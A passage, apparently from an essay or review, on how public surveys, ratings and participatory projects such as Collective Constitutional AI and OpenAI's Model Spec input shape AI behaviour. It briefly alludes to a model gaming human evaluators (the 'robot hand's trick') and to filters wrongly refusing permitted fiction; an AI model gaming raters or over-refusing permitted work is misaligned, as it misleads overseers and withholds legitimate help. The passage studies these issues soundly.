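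Unmet needs can't explain every answer, though. About 22 percent of respondents asked for politeness, one of the most common requests, although most chatbots are already very polite. Only 2 percent asked for privacy, which came first when Carroll and colleagues put it on a list of ethical principles. Respondents may not care much about privacy, or they may see it as the company's responsibility rather than part of how a chatbot behaves.

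The answers about restrictions on what AI will say include both kinds of objection. One respondent complained that an AI had wrongly flagged their fiction, a performance-based objection that a more accurate filter could remove. Others said that users should judge for themselves what is offensive, and a more accurate filter would not satisfy them. A count of people who oppose restrictions would not distinguish between the two.

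Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 conversations between participants and AI models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user preferred the response with the most mistakes. These users could value truth and still reward errors they didn't recognise, just as the evaluators didn't recognise the robot hand's trick.

The researchers argue that hallucinations persist because training methods fail to identify what people want, which seems only partly right. Developers hardly need more data to know that users dislike false statements, but they may not know how to prevent them. Where ratings cause hallucinations, asking for longer or more varied opinions won't help much unless raters can also check the facts.

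### Public input on how AI should behave

Some developers have asked the public directly. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, had 1,000 Americans submit and rank statements about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, participants wanted regulation and were more concerned about good governance than specific risks. The task didn't mention what AI can do, so they may have chosen governance because they care about it most, or because they didn't know which risks were realistic.

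In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues used public input to train a language model. Their method builds on *constitutional AI*, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that only US citizens took part.

A principle can depend on beliefs about AI capability just as much as a rating does, even though it sounds more like a pure statement of values. If people propose that "AI should not give medical advice" only because they think the advice is bad, the rule will still forbid that advice after it becomes good and their reason no longer applies.

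In its 2025 project on the Model Spec, OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, it wrote three responses to represent different opinions and added a fourth from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four responses and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had another AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

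OpenAI's account does not mention briefing participants on what its models can do. Participants could see how well the responses were written, but not how often a model misreads a user's intentions. Their explanations may therefore be the most useful part of the data, because they can show whether a ranking depends on a view of the model's abilities. "Nobody should see this" and "the model can't tell who is asking" could lead to the same ranking, but only the second reason depends on what the model can do. OpenAI used the explanations to check whether participants would support its proposed changes, but it did not ask them about the final proposals.

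The project also did not test whether discussion changes people's minds. Participants gave individual rankings, and OpenAI says future methods should allow more context and more time to deliberate. More deliberation would probably produce more careful answers, but developers would still need to know whether it had changed people's beliefs, their values or both.

Researchers could test whether a discussion changes people's values or their beliefs about a model by asking two questions before and after it. People could rank responses to a novelist's question about poisons, and say whether a model should answer such questions if doing so would help one real poisoner in every 100,000 requests. If their rankings change but their answers about the stated rate don't, the discussion has probably changed what they believe about the model. If both change, people have probably reconsidered how much they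 value openness or fear the harm, provided they accept the stated rate both times.

The developer could also vary the error rate to find the point at which people's preferences switch, as the company did with Eva. It could then allow franker answers only once a model's measured error rate is low enough.
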